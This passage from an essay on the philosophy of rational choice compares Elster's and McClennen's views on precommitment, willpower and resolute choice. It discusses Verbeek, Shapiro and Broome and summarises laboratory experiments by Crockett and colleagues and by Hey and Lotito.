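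The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bratman has since moved away from the idea that rational people act against their current preferences. He now suggests that when it is rational to keep to a plan, the agent may also be under rational pressure to change her preference. If she did so on day 10, she would want to wait and would no longer need to resist the 50.

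## Where the two views agree and where they conflict

Elster and McClennen agree that some people need precommitment, and both treat it as second best. McClennen calls weakness of will a sign of imperfect rationality and regards precommitment as advice for people who are not fully rational. In a note, he finds much the same point in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, "although not always as explicitly as one would like".

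Elster had explored many ways in which people can train their characters. But McClennen says in another note that neither Elster nor the economists who followed Strotz directly considered whether an agent could stop deciding afresh at every step, or why she might want to. McClennen thinks that if she understands how this habit makes her worse off, she has a reason to drop it, whereas Elster doubts that understanding is enough.

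Their main disagreement is about people like the agent on day 10, whom nothing overpowers and whose preference has simply changed.

### A bar called the Sirens

Verbeek approaches this disagreement through his example of Ulysses, an office worker. This time, Ulysses decides to wave at his friends in the bar and walk home to Penelope, dinner and a good night's sleep, and he does so. Walking home seems rational given his decision, and Verbeek asks how a decision could make it rational.

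Whether deciding beforehand would help Ulysses depends on what he expects to happen outside the bar. If he expects to still prefer going home, he can decline the invitation when it comes and needs no earlier decision. If he expects to go in against his better judgement, a decision seems insufficient, because whatever clouds his reason at the bar could also defeat the decision. Verbeek is most interested in the case where Ulysses will think clearly when his friends call, but will by then prefer having a beer to going home. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, he should then go in. Walking on would be counter-preferential choice, which means deliberately choosing something other than what he most prefers at that moment.

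According to Verbeek, Elster treats this case like an expected attack of weakness and would advise Ulysses to use a device, such as taking another route home. Verbeek traces this advice to Elster's 1979 book, which defines preferring one thing to another as choosing it when offered both. On that definition, no one can choose against her own preference. If the agent leaves the 50 on the table on day 10, she must prefer to wait, so her preference has not reversed.

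If Elster holds to this definition, he agrees with McClennen less than he seemed to. Both think a fully rational sailor needs no ropes to get past the Sirens, but Elster's sailor needs none because he still prefers to sail past, whereas McClennen's can sail past even when he would prefer to stay if he were choosing afresh.

But a definition cannot settle what people are able to do. Someone may find the 50 more attractive than waiting and still not take it, whatever we call her attitude. Verbeek follows the economist Amartya Sen in denying that preference and choice are the same thing, and treats preferences as comparative judgements of value. On this view, people can choose against their preferences, which is called counter-preferential choice. Elster's practical reason for distrusting resolutions still holds, however, because it rests on how often people break them.

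### Decisions that bind from within

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro takes a position between the two views. As Verbeek presents it, a genuine decision removes the rejected option. Once Ulysses has decided to go home, he can no longer enter the bar, and his new preference for beer is only a wish. The decision works causally, as Elster's devices do, but like McClennen's resolve it needs nothing outside the agent's mind. McClennen considered a similar idea in 1997, that adopting a plan might make departing from it unfeasible.

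Shapiro's account has the advantage that nobody has to choose against a preference. Verbeek objects that it would make weakness of will too easy to cure, since anyone could do the right thing just by genuinely deciding to. Suppose Ulysses decides to go home and then spends the night drinking. Shapiro would have to say that Ulysses never really decided, whereas most of us would say he made a sensible decision and failed to keep it.

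Shapiro could reply that ropes sometimes break too, and that a decision might only make the bar harder to enter. This would allow for decisions that fail, but it would not answer Verbeek's other objection, that Shapiro explains why Ulysses cannot enter the bar when the question was why he should not.

### Reasons from nothing

Verbeek distinguishes causal commitment from rational commitment. Causal commitment changes the later options or their payoffs, as a locked door or a penalty does. Rational commitment leaves the options as they were but gives the agent a reason to follow the plan. Verbeek builds on Bratman's work on planning. People decide badly in a hurry, so they settle some matters in advance. Ulysses can think calmly as he leaves the office, and he doubts that he will judge as well outside the bar. His earlier decision gives him a reason to disregard the new preference he forms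 there, because he has grounds to distrust the judgement behind it. He has no reason to reopen the question unless he learns something new.

Critics call this bootstrapping, because Ulysses seems to create a reason from nothing. Someone who buys a non-refundable conference ticket may gain a reason to go because her circumstances have changed. If she had merely decided to go, nothing else would have changed, so it would be odd if she now had a reason she lacked a moment earlier.

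The philosopher John Broome avoids the problem by saying that decisions create no reasons. On his view, consistency requires Ulysses either to go home or to give up his decision. Verbeek replies that this leaves out the stability of plans. The reply is strong, since Ulysses could satisfy Broome's requirement by changing his mind at the door of the bar, just when he needs to stick to his decision.

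Verbeek accepts that people sometimes create reasons by deciding. In an example he adapts from the economist Peter Diamond, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter if it lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails, so fairness now requires her to give the treat to Jane, although she could just as well have assigned the sides the other way round. Broome objected in conversation that the reason comes from the fact that Peter would have got the treat on heads. Verbeek answers that this is a fact only because of what the mother decided.

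The example shows that a decision can contribute to a reason, but Verbeek concedes that it does not settle Ulysses' case. The mother had no reason to favour either child before she decided, whereas Ulysses' decision has to prevail over a preference for going into the bar.

For that case he is drawn to a proposal by the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's advice. A patient takes the prescribed antibiotics and doesn't keep reconsidering, because the doctor is better placed to judge what she needs. In the same way, Ulysses can defer to his earlier self if that self was better placed to judge. His reason for deferring then comes from a reason he already had, which was to avoid last-minute mistakes.

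Verbeek's argument answers the bootstrapping objection, but it makes resolve depend on which self is the better judge. McClennen's argument does not depend on that. For him self-doubt weakens the case for resolve, whereas Verbeek's Ulysses commits himself because he doubts his later judgement. On day 10 the agent has had plenty of time to compare two sums of money, so Verbeek's argument supports waiting only if the nearness of the 50 distorts her judgement. Many people would say that it does, but the discount formula cannot show this, because it describes how her valuation changes and not whether the new valuation is a mistake.

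### Whose orders to follow

Verbeek tests his view on Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "totally yucky" but has seen slightly older boys start to like them and expects that he will too. Verbeek thinks Mark should not resolve now to avoid girls for ever, because Mark expects a real change in what is good for him and has no reason to think that he will judge it badly at 16. Mark therefore needs neither rational nor causal commitment. Ulysses needs rational commitment if he expects his judgement to be clouded, and causal commitment if he expects to be unable to act on his reasons or his decision.

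McClennen's restriction on resolve gives the same result for Mark, since a vow to avoid girls would be tyranny over the teenager. Elster's student who fears losing her ideals in middle age is a harder case. Like Mark, she expects a lasting change in her values, but she thinks the change will be for the worse. Her middle-aged self may think her youthful ideals were the worse ones, and neither self is a neutral judge.

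Pelc raises the same difficulty about Ulysses' crew, asking how they know which Ulysses to trust. Foresight is not enough to give the earlier self authority, even though the first Ulysses foresaw the second and told the crew to ignore him. Suppose that Mark, at 11, foresees that he will protest at 16 and makes a friend promise to drag him away from girls anyway. When Mark is 16, the friend should still ignore that instruction. The crew also know that the song has killed other sailors, which would give them good reason to keep rowing even if Ulysses had never given the first order.

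Pelc applied the question to politics in a lecture at Oxford on 12 November 2025. According to the University of Oxford's report *The Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture by Krzysztof Pelc*, he compared people who give in to impulse with leaders who print money before elections or please lobbies, and asked when constraints keep us disciplined and when they become oppressive.

Perhaps no single self should prevail. *Ulysses' will*, an article on controlling one's future behaviour through external constraints, proposes that agents maximise expected utility over all their successive selves. A simple way to apply this to the running example is to add up what each plan is worth to the agent on each day, though someone still has to decide which days' selves count. From day 0 to day 10, taking the 50 totals about 151 and waiting unaided about 142, so she should take the 50. If the sum runs to day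 13, waiting gains another 183 and is clearly better, assuming that she has already spent the 50 and gets nothing more from it.

### Willpower and binding in the laboratory

Whether people can hold to a plan without help is partly an empirical question. *Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) compared willpower with precommitment in 58 men in Cambridge and 20 in Amsterdam. Each man first rated pictures of women in lingerie and swimwear, which then served as rewards. He could immediately see a picture he liked a little, or wait about four, seven or ten seconds for one he liked more. Every trial lasted 19 seconds whatever he chose, so choosing the immediate picture did not end the experiment sooner.

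Each man did 42 trials of each of four tasks:

| Task | Choice at the start | Lesser picture during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Willpower | None | Available |
| Opt-Out | Lesser picture now or better one later | Available |
| Choice | Lesser picture now or better one later | Unavailable |
| Precommitment | Whether to commit to the better picture | Unavailable if he committed |

In both cities, the men chose the better picture more often in the Precommitment task than in the Willpower task. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 such experiments in Cambridge and about twice in 1,000 in Amsterdam. The men also chose the better picture more often in the Precommitment task than in the Opt-Out task in both cities, but the difference between the Precommitment and Choice tasks was clear only in Cambridge.

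Crockett and colleagues report that precommitment helped the most impulsive men most, with correlations of 0.62 in Cambridge and 0.50 in Amsterdam. Part of this correlation comes from how they measured impulsivity and benefit. They defined impulsivity as giving in during the Willpower task, and measured the benefit of precommitment against an average that included the same task, so a man who did badly on that task would score high on both.

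These results support Elster's practical advice, at least for waits of a few seconds. They bear less directly on McClennen, who objects to precommitment mainly because of its costs, since precommitment was free here. The Willpower task doesn't closely match resolute choice because the men made no choice before the wait began. The Opt-Out task is closer, because a man could choose the better picture and then had to stand by his choice while the other remained available. A substantial number switched during the wait, and more switched when the wait was longer.

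Those who held out may have gone on preferring the better picture. To demonstrate counter-preferential choice, an experiment would have to show that someone now preferred the lesser picture and still refused it. Even that would show only that such a choice is possible, not that it is rational. Elster's walker, who goes out in a blizzard to buy a toothbrush, also has plenty of willpower but has no good reason to go.

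Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to identify all three kinds of chooser among 50 students at the University of York, using choices that involved risk instead of temptation. Many people prefer a certain £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so this pattern violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.

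In one of the problems, a student could stop at once and receive a 25 per cent chance of £31 and otherwise £1. If she went on, she had a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and the gamble on £50, and otherwise got nothing. Suppose she has the preferences just described, and at the start likes stopping less than a 20 per cent chance of £50. The three approaches then lead to different results:

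| Chooser | What she does | Her prospects at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Goes on, planning to gamble, then takes the £30 | 25 per cent chance of £30 |
| Sophisticated | Stops at once | 25 per cent chance of £31, otherwise £1 |
| Resolute | Goes on and gambles as planned | 20 per cent chance of £50 |

Stopping has the same role as the agreement on day 0. It leaves the student £1 better off than the myopic chooser whatever happens, but she prefers the resolute plan.

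The students worked through twelve such decision trees and bid money for the right to play them. Hey and Lotito then classified each student as the kind of chooser that best fitted their choices and bids. They found 25 myopic (they say "naïve"), 20 resolute and only 5 sophisticated. The distinction makes no difference to people who follow expected utility theory. Among the 28 students who clearly departed from it, 15 were myopic, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

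The number of resolute students surprised Hey and Lotito, who had expected resoluteness to be difficult. They suggest that the students used the 15 minutes they had for each set of four trees to work out a strategy and saw that it was better to stick to it. But gambling on £50 as planned is not much like refusing a drink, because the students' preferences changed after they had survived a risk, not because a reward had come closer. The students also never chose between the £30 and the gamble without an earlier risk, so the evidence that the resolute ones would have preferred the £30 if they had started afresh comes from a statistical model of their tastes.

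If the model is right, some people do choose against the preference they would have in a fresh problem, which is evidence against the view that nobody can. It does not show that choosing this way is rational. Myopic students were the largest group, and neither Elster nor McClennen would conclude from this that myopic choice is rational.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues had participants estimate the odds from a box of coloured squares that kept changing places. Each participant divided a sum of money between left and right, chance picked a side, and the participant divided the money on that side again before a final draw. A significant proportion chose consistently, either because they were resolute or sophisticated, or because they followed expected utility theory. Myopic choice was slightly more common when no real money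 was at stake.
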